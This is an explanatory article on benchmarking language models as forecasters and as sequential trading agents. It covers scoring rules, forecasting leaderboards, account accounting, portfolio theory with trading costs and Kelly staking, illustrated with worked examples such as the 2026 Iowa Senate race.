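# Evaluating language models as sequential trading agents

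## Forecasting tests, trading tests and how an account works

Researchers have two main ways to test how well language models judge the future. In a single-step forecasting benchmark, a model gives a probability for an event, and the organisers score each answer separately once they know the outcome. The model stakes no money, and its answer to one question doesn't affect the next. In a sequential trading benchmark, the model manages an account of real or simulated money. It repeatedly decides what to buy, sell or keep, and each decision changes the cash and holdings it has for the next one. Software around the model, called its harness, builds the prompts, passes on the orders and keeps the account's records.

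Forecasting tests and trading tests overlap, because a trader who cannot forecast has little basis for choosing trades. Forecasting tests are easier to start with, because a forecast can be scored with one line of arithmetic, whereas scoring an account requires a ledger.

### Scoring one forecast

In November 2026 Josh Turek, a Democrat, won a US Senate race in Iowa. The day before the vote, Good Judgment, a company that sells predictions by forecasters with strong track records, gave him a 52% chance of winning. The price on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, implied a 43% chance. Both numbers come from Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026).

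The Brier score of a forecast is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Good Judgment's 52% scores (0.52 − 1)² = 0.230, and Polymarket's 43% scores 0.325. Lower scores are better, and benchmarks report the mean over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, treat that score as the mark of an uninformed forecast.

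The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better here, and zero is perfect. Good Judgment gets ln 0.52 = −0.65 and Polymarket gets ln 0.43 = −0.84.

| Stated chance of a Turek win | Brier, Turek wins | Brier, Turek loses | Log, Turek wins | Log, Turek loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.325 | 0.185 | −0.84 | −0.56 |
| 52% | 0.230 | 0.270 | −0.65 | −0.73 |
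| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the log score as minus infinity for a forecast of 0% on the correct outcome.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probability she believes, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse one. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. To prove this for the Brier score, suppose she believes the chance of an event is p but states q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p.

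Other scores that look reasonable fail this test. One is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square. A forecaster who believes 52% expects a distance of 0.499 if she states 52%, but 0.480 if she states 100%. Because exaggerating improves her expected score, a benchmark with that rule would receive mostly forecasts of 0% and 100%.

Honest forecasts score best on average, but not on every question. If Turek had lost, Polymarket would have had the better score in Iowa, and neither forecast would have been unreasonable. Good Judgment therefore scored 16 Senate races, and its forecasters averaged 0.086 against Polymarket's 0.101, assuming that the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. The sample is still small, the company was scoring its own forecasters, and the results of races decided on the same night tend to be correlated. But both sets of forecasts covered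 the same races. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of questions mix the forecaster's skill with how predictable the events were.

### Where forecasting stands

The main forecasting benchmarks are live, with questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues designed around sets of 1,000 questions released every two weeks. The questions come from prediction markets, forecasting sites and datasets on subjects such as armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models and agents on questions that an automated pipeline collects and resolves. Open-ended questions carry 70% of the overall FutureX score under the weights given in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction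 Agents* (2026), so a high score depends more on naming the right answer than on stating a good probability. Metaculus' *FutureEval* combines a leaderboard of models with tournaments for forecasting bots, in which professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

The latest FutureEval result is close to a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Metaculus computes these points from the log score, as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. A team would gain a lead of about 0.26 by assigning a probability of 50.1% where its opponent assigned 50%. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large in roughly 94% of such samples. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20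 points, a significant difference.

However, the team that tied with the professionals was made up of selected bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each outscored every bot.

Results from ForecastBench support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. However, the Institute last collected human forecasts in 2024 and used extrapolation to cover the period since, a method it says grows less reliable with time. Tournaments with current human entrants don't need this extrapolation. De Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing firms, reports in *Tetlock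 Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the first ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August. These agents are mostly specialised systems, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that nobody has established whether the leading systems on ForecastBench forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment competes with these systems and so has a reason to be critical, but the objection is sound, and it matters more for trading than for forecasting. A model that copies an accurate market price will get a good Brier score, but it will have no edge (the difference between its own probability and the market's) and so no expected profit from trading at that price.

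### Two days in one account

Suppose a model has $10,000 in cash and can buy and sell one company's shares, which last traded at $50.00. Trading benchmarks keep a similar record of a model's cash and shares.

On the first day the model sends an order, which is a request to trade, to buy 100 shares. The resulting trade is called the fill, and its price can differ from the price the model saw. This order fills at $50.10, and the broker charges a $5 fee. At the market price of $50.00, the account is now worth $9,985, so it has lost $15 even though the market price hasn't moved. The shares rise to $51.00 by the close.

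On the second day the share price drops to $48.00. The model sells 60 of its 100 shares, the order fills at $47.90, and the broker charges another $5. By the close the price has recovered to $49.00.

| Moment | Cash | Shares | Market price | Account value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | 0 | $50.00 | $10,000 |
| After the purchase | $4,985 | 100 | $50.00 | $9,985 |
| Close, day one | $4,985 | 100 | $51.00 | $10,085 |
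| Midday, day two | $4,985 | 100 | $48.00 | $9,785 |
| After the sale | $7,854 | 40 | $48.00 | $9,774 |
| Close, day two | $7,854 | 40 | $49.00 | $9,814 |

The return is the change in the account's value divided by its starting value, here −1.86% over the two days (+0.85% on the first and −2.69% on the second). Of the $186 loss, $100 came from the fall in price from $50 to $49 on 100 shares, $10 from fees, and $16 from fills slightly worse than the market price. The remaining $60 was lost by selling 60 shares just before the price recovered by a dollar. We can't tell from the ledger alone whether that sale followed from a bad forecast at midday or was a sensible cut in risk that happened to cost money.

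Drawdown is the fall from the account's highest value so far. The account peaked at $10,085 and was worth $9,774 just after the sale, a drawdown of 3.1%. A benchmark that recorded values only at the close would report 2.7% for the same trades. Benchmarks usually publish the maximum drawdown, which is the largest drawdown of the whole test.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what Treasury bills pay) divided by the standard deviation of returns, which measures how much they vary. If we ignore two days' interest, the average daily return is −0.92% and the standard deviation is 2.50%, which gives a daily ratio of −0.37. Analysts usually convert this to a yearly figure by multiplying by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. The yearly ratio is −5.8, which is very poor, but it is based on only two daily returns, too few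 to be reliable.

Turnover is the amount traded relative to the size of the account. The model bought $5,010 of shares and sold $2,874, for a turnover of 79% of the average closing value. US mutual funds count only the smaller of purchases and sales, which would make the figure 29%. Trading costs grow with turnover. Fees and poor fills came to $26 on $7,884 of trades, or 33 basis points (hundredths of a percent). An account that traded this way every day would need a substantial edge just to break even.

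### From filings to portfolios

Early finance tests for language models resembled reading comprehension tests. The model read a company filing, such as an annual report, and answered a question about it, for instance how much the operating margin had changed. The answer was already in the document, and the tests involved no market or trading account.

*INVESTORBENCH* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on trading a single asset. Once a day, each model chose "buy", "sell" or "hold" for one stock, cryptocurrency or exchange-traded fund, using recorded prices and news. Li and colleagues described the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a series of choices by an agent that sees only part of the state of the world. Each day's profit or loss was the reward, and the aim was to maximise the expected total, whereas a forecasting benchmark would have scored each day's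 prediction separately. They reported cumulative return, Sharpe ratio, volatility and maximum drawdown, and compared the models with "buy and hold", the strategy of buying at the start and then doing nothing.

The models in that test, GPT-4 and its contemporaries, are now of historical interest, but the results show how hard such numbers can be to interpret. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model had the worst result of the 13 on Microsoft, a 10.3% loss, and the best on Johnson & Johnson, a 21.9% gain, so a ranking from either stock alone would have been badly misleading. Five of the models also had exactly the same maximum drawdown on Microsoft as buy and hold, 9.428%. They probably held the shares through the fall, in which case that part of their record reflects Microsoft's share price more than their decisions.

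These tests gradually came to include portfolios. Li and colleagues mention FinCon, an earlier trading agent that managed portfolios of three stocks. When an account holds several assets, money the model puts into one is unavailable for the others, so the model has to compare opportunities as well as judge each one. Some forecasting benchmarks now also report market returns. Prophet Arena, the subject of *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, does so alongside its scores for live forecasts.

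There was already reason to expect that forecasting scores and trading results would sometimes disagree. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the M6 competition, in which entrants submitted both forecasts and investment decisions, for the distinction between predictive skill and profitable decisions. The invented account illustrates this in a simple way. Suppose that before trading began the model had given a 60% chance that the shares would close above $50 on the second day. They closed at $49, so its Brier score is 0.36. If it had bought 10 shares because of that forecast and held them, it would have lost $16. If it had bought 190, it would have lost $214, with the same Brier score. There are rules for turning a probability into a position size. The Kelly stake, for example, is the fraction of wealth that maximises long-run growth when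 the probabilities are known. But a forecaster never has to choose a size.

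## Why a series of trades is more than a series of forecasts

A forecaster can change a 60% chance on Monday to 40% on Tuesday for free, but a trader starts Tuesday with Monday's position and must pay to change it. This difference does not obviously call for a separate kind of test, because some well-known results in finance imply that an investor can often ignore it.

### The decision problem

Trading is a sequential decision problem. The table lists the parts of such a problem, with the midday sale from the invented account as an example.

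| Part | Meaning | Midday on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Market state, m | Everything that determines how prices will move, most of it hidden | The company's prospects, other traders' plans |
| Account state, x | What the agent carries into the decision: cash, holdings, open orders, borrowing, past results | $4,985 in cash and 100 shares |
| Observation | What the agent sees of both | Its own account, the $48.00 price, the news |
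| Action, a | What the agent decides to do | Sell 60 shares |
| Account update | The rule that turns the old account, the action and the prices into a new account | $7,854 in cash and 40 shares |
| Objective | What the agent tries to make as large as possible over the whole test | For example, expected final wealth less a penalty for risk |

An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from everything it has observed so far, and a trading test compares policies. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation. For an agent that cares only about its final wealth, the equation is

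V_t(x, m) = max_a E[V_{t+1}(x′, m′)].

Here V_t(x, m) is the best result the agent can expect from time t onwards if it has account x in market m. The agent picks the action with the highest expected V for tomorrow's account x′ and market m′. On the last day, V is the utility of the remaining wealth. An agent that can't see all of m has to average over what it believes m might be. The expectation over m′ requires forecasting, while x′ reflects the parts of trading that a forecasting test leaves out.

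In *LiveTradeBench*, a trading test for language models, Yu, Li and You (2025) treat the agent as a small trader. Prices and news change independently of its trades, which change only its own holdings. Yu and colleagues justify this assumption by using heavily traded assets, in which one account's orders have a negligible effect on the price.

A large trader's orders also move prices. *LQG for portfolio optimization* (2016) therefore distinguishes the prices at which the investor decides from the prices at which the orders fill. In *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013), the average price moves in proportion to the size of the order, so the cost grows with the square of the size. If buying 1,000 shares raises the average price by 2 cents, the added cost is $20. Buying 2,000 shares raises it by 4 cents, and the added cost is $80.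 The paper also covers the case in which the price change lasts for a while, so that today's order makes tomorrow's trade more expensive too.

If a trader is small enough that its trades don't affect prices, test designers can replay recorded prices to any agent. For a large trader, they would have to simulate prices that never occurred. The rest of this section mostly assumes a small trader. That makes it harder to show that a series of trades is more than a series of forecasts, because a large trader's decisions are linked through the market as well as through the account.

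### One forecast, several right actions

The case for a separate test starts with the fact that today's trade changes tomorrow's cash and holdings, as in the invented account. The trade may also bring the account up against a limit on borrowing or on the size of one holding.

The premise that the account affects which action is best is more open to dispute. If an agent could swap any portfolio for any other without trading costs, delays or limits, it wouldn't matter what it already held. Even with all its money in one stock, it could sell that stock without loss and buy another. The premise therefore holds only if some cost, delay or limit makes earlier trades hard to undo.

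The argument also assumes that agents with the same forecasts can follow different policies. This is true of language models that choose their own trades, but it wouldn't be if one fixed formula turned every model's forecasts into orders.

If these premises hold, scoring each prediction separately cannot rank policies, because two agents with identical forecasts get the same score even if one manages its account better than the other.

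Suppose a stock is expected to rise 0.10% tomorrow, and each purchase or sale costs 0.10% of the amount traded. We can ignore risk and compounding.

| Starting position | Outlook after tomorrow | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | No further rise | Buy, sell after one day | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10% |
| No shares | No further rise | Do nothing | 0 |
| Holds the stock | No further rise | Sell now | −0.10% |
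| Holds the stock | No further rise | Keep for a day, then sell | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0 |
| Holds the stock | No further rise | Keep | +0.10% |
| No shares | Same rise on each of four more days | Buy, sell after five days | 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30% |

Three agents can all forecast that a stock will rise tomorrow and still need to act differently. An agent without the stock should stay out if the rise will last only a day, an agent that already owns it should keep it, and an agent that expects five such days should buy. A benchmark that asked only about tomorrow's price would give all three the same score.

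An agent with accurate forecasts can still lose money if it follows the wrong trading policy. Suppose two agents both correctly expect a gain of 0.10% on each of the five days. One buys every morning and sells every evening, for an expected loss of 0.50% over the week. The other buys once and holds, for an expected gain of 0.30%. A third agent forecasts only 0.05% a day, but it still calculates a small profit from holding for five days (0.25 − 0.20), so it buys once. Since the true figure is 0.10%, its expected gain is also 0.30%, which is better than the first agent's result despite the less accurate forecast.

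Forecasts usually fade gradually rather than staying constant for five days and then vanishing. If the expected rise starts at 0.10% and keeps four-fifths of its strength each day, the total is 0.10/(1 − 0.8) = 0.50%, again enough to cover the cost of a purchase and a sale. A signal that fades at this rate would break even if it started at only 0.04%, well below the cost of a single trade. *Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) makes this point against the simple rule of trading whenever the signal exceeds the cost. That rule ignores how long the signal lasts, and a trade that loses money on its first day can be worth making for the gains on later days.

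*Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) gives an exact solution for a trader who follows a forecast for one asset, pays a cost proportional to the size of each trade, and has a fixed position limit in either direction. The best policy is to always hold the largest allowed position, either long (a bet on a rise) or short (a bet on a fall). The trader switches to long only when the forecast rises above an upper threshold, and to short only when it falls below a lower one. Between the thresholds she keeps her current position, so two traders with the same forecast can hold opposite positions and both be right not to trade.

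### When one period at a time is enough

The strongest objection comes from two 1969 papers, one by Paul Samuelson and one by Robert Merton. They study an investor who repeatedly divides her wealth between assets over a lifetime and spends some of it along the way. Under certain conditions, she does best by dividing her wealth in each period as if that period were the only one, even though her choices seem to depend on one another.

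*Discrete-Time Dynamic Programming* (Toda, 2017) gives a short derivation of Samuelson's result. It assumes that returns in each period come from the same distribution and don't depend on the past, and that trading is free. The investor has constant relative risk aversion, so the fraction of her wealth she is willing to risk doesn't depend on how rich she is. Her utility from spending c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means she is more cautious.

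Because the utility function has this form, doubling her wealth lets her double every part of her plan, and the value of the plan changes by a fixed factor. The value of having wealth w with n periods to go is therefore k_n · w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where k_n is a number that depends on n but not on w. If she spends c now and puts the rest in a portfolio θ with return R(θ), next period's wealth is R(θ)(w − c). The expected value of the future is then

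k_{n−1} · (w − c)^(1−γ) · E[R(θ)^(1−γ)]/(1−γ).

The portfolio θ appears only in the last factor, which contains neither her wealth nor the time remaining. She should therefore pick the same θ in every period.

Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, proved the same for an investor who can trade at every instant, and derived a formula for her portfolio. With one risky asset and one safe one, she should hold a share (α − r)/(γσ²) of her wealth in the risky asset, where α is the risky asset's expected return, r is the safe return and σ is the standard deviation of the risky return. If a stock is expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, σ is 20% and γ is 2, the share is 0.05/(2 × 0.04) = 62.5%. The formula doesn't include past gains or losses, and Merton wrote that price changes and wealth have "zero relevance for the portfolio decision".

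This result still partly holds when the conditions are relaxed. In *Asset Allocation*, Wachter (2010) reviews portfolio choice when investment opportunities change over time in a partly predictable way. The best portfolio is then the one-period portfolio plus an adjustment that hedges against future changes in opportunities. A more cautious investor, with γ above 1, holds less of an asset that pays off when opportunities are good, because she needs the money less then. A bolder investor, with γ below 1, holds more of it, to have more money to invest at those times. At γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility, the two motives cancel and the adjustment disappears, so the investor can still decide one period at a time.

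A change in preferences has a larger effect. Merton also solved the problem for an investor with constant absolute risk aversion, who keeps a fixed number of dollars in the risky asset. If her wealth doubles, the right fraction to hold in that asset halves, so it depends on her past results. Merton found these preferences less plausible as a description of behaviour.

The objection applies strongly to some trading tests. Yu and colleagues' formula for updating the account calculates the agent's new holdings from the account's total value, the percentages the agent chose and the new prices, with no term for trading costs. The agent's previous holdings matter only through their value. If the objective also satisfied Samuelson's conditions, a designer could drop the running account and give the model a fresh sum to invest each day. The test would be cheaper to run, and the days would be easier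 to compare.

The designer still couldn't replace the test with a forecasting benchmark. Samuelson and Merton showed that an investor's choices need not be linked over time, but she still has to decide how much to invest, and a forecasting benchmark doesn't measure that decision. For the investor whose best share in stocks is 62.5%, holding that share is worth as much as a guaranteed return about 1.6 percentage points a year above Treasury bills. If she had the same forecast but borrowed to put 200% of her wealth in stocks, the portfolio would be worth only as much to her as a guaranteed return 6 points below Treasury bills. The Brier score would be the same for both portfolios because it measures only the forecast.

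### What trading costs change

Merton's investor has to trade constantly to keep 62.5% of her wealth in the stock. She sells a little whenever the stock rises faster than the safe asset and pushes its share above that level, and buys whenever the share falls below it. Magill and Constantinides (1976), in *Portfolio Selection with Transactions Costs*, called the resulting volume of trading completely unrealistic and asked what the same investor would do if each trade cost a percentage of its value.

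In *Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs*, Davis and Norman (1990) worked out the best policy for an investor with a bank account and one stock. She should leave her portfolio alone while its proportions stay within a region around those that would be best without transaction costs. When price movements would push the portfolio outside that region, she should trade only enough to keep it inside. On a graph of bank holdings against stock holdings, the region is a wedge, because each fixed proportion is a straight line from the origin. The wedge's edges have no simple formula, so Davis and Norman provide an algorithm to compute them.

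To see how this affects the objection, suppose that the region for our investor runs from 55% to 70% in stocks (the limits are invented). Three people have $10,000 each, the same forecasts and the same attitude to risk, but hold 40%, 60% and 80% in stocks. The first should buy $1,500 of stock to reach 55%, the second should do nothing, and the third should sell $1,000 to reach 70%. Only their holdings differ, yet each needs a different action. A percentage cost is therefore enough to restore this premise, which fails when trading is free.

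Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen reached a different rule, because in their model costs grow with the square of the trade. Small trades are then almost free, so it pays to trade a little all the time. The best new position is

x_t = (1 − s)·x_{t−1} + s·aim_t,

where s is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. The investor moves part of the way from her current holdings to an "aim". The aim is a weighted average of the position that would be best today without costs and the positions that she expects to be best on later dates. Higher costs make s smaller and give more of the weight to later dates.

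For example, if we ignore discounting and set the cost parameter in their model to twice the investor's risk aversion, s is one half. The aim then puts half its weight on today's best position, a quarter on tomorrow's, an eighth on the day after's, and so on. Suppose that without costs she would hold 100 shares today, and that this number shrinks towards zero as the signal behind it fades.

| How the signal fades | Aim | Order if she has no shares | Order if she has 80 shares |
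|---|---|---|---|
| Loses a tenth each day | 91 | Buy 45 | Buy 5 |
| Halves each day | 67 | Buy 33 | Sell 7 |
| Gone after one day | 50 | Buy 25 | Sell 15 |

Her forecast for the next day's return is the same throughout the table, but the right trade ranges from buying 45 shares to selling 15. If she counted the cost of today's trade but didn't look beyond tomorrow, she would buy 33 shares if she held none and 7 if she held 80, no matter how quickly the signal was fading.

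Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen also tested the rule on commodity futures, with predictions based on returns over the past five days, twelve months and five years. After costs, its Sharpe ratio was about 20% higher than that of the best strategy that looked only one period ahead. Both strategies used the same predictions and took costs into account, so the difference came from planning. But the test used past data and signals the researchers had chosen, so the exact figure shouldn't be expected to carry over to other markets.

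Since these rules are formulas, ordinary software could apply them using a model's forecasts, and the model wouldn't need to master them. This would be a sensible way to build a trading system, and if every model used the same software, their forecasts alone would determine the ranking. But the software would need more than the usual forecasting question provides. *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (2026), which restates Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen's rule, stresses that forecasts enter through the position the investor is trading towards, not only through the expected return over the next period. A benchmark would therefore have to collect forecasts for a whole path of expected returns, along with their risks. Even then, it would test the forecasts that go into a policy someone else had written. A firm may want to know how good those forecasts are, but they wouldn't show how well the model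 manages an account.

### Repeated forecasting without an account

A third kind of test, between single forecasts and trading, has a model revise its forecasts as news arrives. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the news from late December 2025 to the end of March 2026, one day at a time. Its 330 questions were written from Al Jazeera articles and are all about events after the models' training data ended. An agent can search a collection of about seven million articles, which grows with each simulated day. The environment itself offers only two actions, submitting a forecast and moving to the next day.

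The questions were open-ended, so agents had to come up with as many as five possible outcomes and give each a probability. Goel and colleagues scored them with a version of the Brier score in which 1 is complete confidence in the right answer, 0 is no forecast, and −1 is complete confidence in a wrong answer. In its final forecasts, GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, ranked the right answer first on about 25% of questions. Several open-weight models scored below zero in their standard harnesses, so they would have done better by not answering. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is of less lasting interest than the experiments on how agents revised their forecasts.

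In one of these experiments, Goel and colleagues gave every agent the same poor starting forecasts, taken from the weakest model. All the agents improved on them, but their final scores were still negative, even though they were told as questions resolved that they were below zero. Some of the same models had finished above zero when they started from their own forecasts. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 got 31.2% of questions right when it answered each one afresh a day before it resolved, but only 24.8% when it had revised its forecasts daily, with access to the same news by the end. Anchoring on earlier answers is one likely reason. But the model also had to keep track of hundreds of questions in the simulation, while the fresh run let it concentrate on one at a time, so the gap reflects both problems.

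Unlike ForecastBench, FutureSim therefore tests whether a model keeps its beliefs up to date over months. Agents carry notes and earlier forecasts from one day to the next, and the three models that Goel and colleagues ran without the ability to keep notes all did worse. But an agent's past actions don't restrict what it can do next, and the best forecast on any day depends on the evidence available that day, not on the previous forecast.

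In FutureSim, an agent that stays close to yesterday's forecast when the evidence has changed is making a mistake. When trading has costs, however, staying close to yesterday's position is often correct, and Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen's rule explicitly makes the old position part of the new one. A good trader therefore has to revise her beliefs fully but her holdings only partly. A trading record by itself may not show which of these an agent failed to do, but FutureSim can test how an agent revises its beliefs without its trading decisions affecting the result.

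Goel and colleagues left out actions that affect the world so that they could replay real events without having to guess how those actions would have changed them. They could still have included a small trader's account, since its trades don't affect the world either. They compared some of the forecasts with prices on Polymarket and found that GPT-5.5 was ahead of the market on some questions, including the winner of the Super Bowl, and clearly worse on others, such as the Grammys. They suggest that the forecasts that were ahead could have earned large profits. That would have depended on how much the model staked on each market, what price it got, and how much money it had left after any losses on markets such as the Grammys.

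## When a better forecast earns more money, and when it does not

How much a forecast earns depends on how much the trader stakes on it. In 1956 John Kelly worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If a trader always bets that amount at fair odds, the gap between her log score and the market's determines exactly how fast her account grows. This result is the best theoretical argument for judging traders by their forecasts alone, but it depends on conditions that often don't hold in practice.

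### The Kelly stake

Suppose a contract costs q dollars and pays $1 if an event happens. The true probability p is higher than q, and a trader stakes a fraction f of her wealth. Each dollar she owns becomes 1 + f(1 − q)/q if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't. The logarithm of her wealth therefore grows on average by

g(f) = p ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. The logarithm matters because gains and losses compound. Wealth after many bets is a product of the separate results, so its logarithm is a sum, and over a long series the average growth per bet settles near g. The derivative of g is zero at

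f = (p − q)/(1 − q),

which is the Kelly stake. If p is below q, she should instead bet against the event, at a price of 1 − q, and stake (q − p)/q.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out how a Kelly bet changes a trader's wealth. If she gives an event probability p and the market price implies probability q, her wealth is multiplied by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. In both cases, the factor is the probability she gave to what happened, divided by the probability the price implied for it.

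In the Iowa Senate race, Good Judgment gave Turek a 52% chance and Polymarket's price implied 43%. A trader with $10,000 who trusted Good Judgment's forecast would have staked 15.8% of her money (0.09/0.57), or $1,579, on 3,672 contracts. Turek's win would have left her with $12,093, which is 0.52/0.43 times her starting wealth. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.19, the same as the gap between Good Judgment's log score of −0.65 and Polymarket's of −0.84. If Turek had lost, the trader would have had $8,421.

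### Why the log score measures growth

The same holds for a series of bets, where the trader's total log score minus the market's equals the logarithm of her final wealth divided by her starting wealth. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains this for a gambler and a bookmaker. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the log score for this reason and counts it in bits, so a lead of one bit means the trader has doubled her money.

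To see what growth to expect, we have to separate the trader's belief, b, from the true probability, p. Her expected log growth per bet is

p ln(b/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − b)/(1 − q)) = D(p, q) − D(p, b).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. D(p, b) is the average log score a forecaster loses by stating b when the true probability is p, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. Growth is therefore the market's divergence from the truth minus the forecaster's. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a betting test for language models, gives the result in this form. If the true probability is 60% and the price is 50 cents, the market's divergence is 0.020. A forecaster who says 55% has a divergence of 0.005, so her wealth grows by about 1.5% per bet.

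If all these conditions held, a trading test would be unnecessary, because every account's final value could be calculated from a table of log scores and prices, and the ranking would be the same. The derivation does not require the price to be anyone's belief, so it still applies when prices differ from traders' average beliefs, as they generally do in prediction markets (Meister, 2024, *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*).

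One of the conditions is fair odds, meaning that the prices for and against an event add up to exactly $1 and the trader can buy at either. Suppose she knows that the true probability is 60% but has to pay 52 cents instead of 50. The extra two cents reduce her best growth rate by more than a third, from 2.0% to 1.3%. She may also be unable to bet against an event. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) shows that in this case a forecast below the price is worth nothing to her, however much better it is than the market's. The derivation also assumes that each bet settles before the next one begins. Questions on a forecasting leaderboard usually overlap, so a trader betting on all of them would have to divide her money.

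The result also applies only to the log score, whereas many leaderboards use the Brier score. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible outcomes in which the two scores disagree.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Market price | 80¢ | 10¢ | 10¢ |
| Forecast | 64% | 32% | 4% |

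The forecast and the market are both badly wrong. The forecast has a slightly better expected Brier score, but a trader who uses it to make Kelly bets loses 28% of her wealth on average. Gu and colleagues attribute the loss to the Kelly rule's assumption that the forecast is true. They are right, but the loss could have been predicted from the log score, because the forecast gives the most likely outcome only a 4% probability, while the market gives it 10%.

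### Staking too much

A trader can have an excellent forecast and still lose money by betting too much on it. Suppose the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60%. The Kelly stake is then 20% of wealth. The table shows how an account of $10,000 would do over 100 such bets if it won 60 of them, the typical number.

| Stake | Belief for which this is the Kelly stake | Log growth per bet | Account after 60 wins and 40 losses |
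|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | +1.5% | $45,000 |
| 20% | 60% | +2.0% | $74,900 |
| 40% | 70% | −0.2% | $7,830 |
| 50% | 75% | −3.4% | $334 |

A trader who wins 60 of 100 even-money bets still loses almost all her money if she stakes half of it each time. A win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and her 20 extra wins are too few to make up for 40 such pairs.

Her average result is much higher. Each bet has an expected gain of 10%, so the average account would hold about $138 million after 100 bets. Almost all of that average comes from a few extremely lucky accounts. A researcher who compared stakes by average final wealth would therefore recommend a stake that ruins most people who use it.

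The Brier score can also mislead when the trader's belief is 70%. This belief and the market price are both ten percentage points from the true probability, so they have the same expected Brier score. But a trader who acts on this belief with full Kelly stakes slowly loses money. Her overconfident forecast has a slightly worse expected log score than the market price, and the difference is exactly her rate of loss.

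### Betting when the probability is uncertain

Real traders don't know p and have to estimate it. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, notes that putting estimates into the Kelly formula leads to overbetting, with more risk and lower returns. This happens even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose again that the truth is 60% and the price is 50 cents. A trader estimates 50% half the time and 70% the other half, so her average estimate is correct. When she estimates 50% she doesn't bet, and when she estimates 70% she stakes 40% of her account and slowly loses money.

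The usual remedy is fractional Kelly, staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. If this trader used half Kelly, she would stake 20% whenever she bet, and her wealth would grow by about 1.0% per opportunity. When the forecast is right, half Kelly still keeps about three-quarters of the growth, as the table above shows for a stake halved from 20% to 10%.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives a formula for the best fraction, a standard result of Bayesian statistics:

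s²/(s² + τ²),

where s is the typical size of the trader's real edges and τ is the typical size of her estimation errors. To see where it comes from, suppose that edges are small and that the errors are unrelated to them. If she stakes a fraction k of Kelly, her expected growth is proportional to

k·s² − k²(s² + τ²)/2.

The first term is the gain from her real edge. The second is the growth lost to volatility, which rises with the square of the stake and includes the effect of stakes she places because of her errors. The expression is largest when k equals the value given by the formula above. In the example, the edge and the errors are both ten percentage points, so the best fraction is one half. At full Kelly (k = 1), the expression becomes (s² − τ²)/2, so a trader whose errors are as large as her edges can expect no growth.

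Beygelzimer and colleagues show that fractional Kelly betting, which stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, is the same as making a full Kelly bet on the belief λb + (1 − λ)q, a weighted average of the trader's forecast b and the market price q. In a simple model, λ depends on how much evidence the forecast and the price are each based on. If the trader's forecast is based on 20 relevant cases and the price on 80, she should give her forecast a weight of 20/(20 + 80) = 0.2. If everyone in the market were perfectly rational, the price would already include whatever she knew, and she should set λ to zero and not trade.

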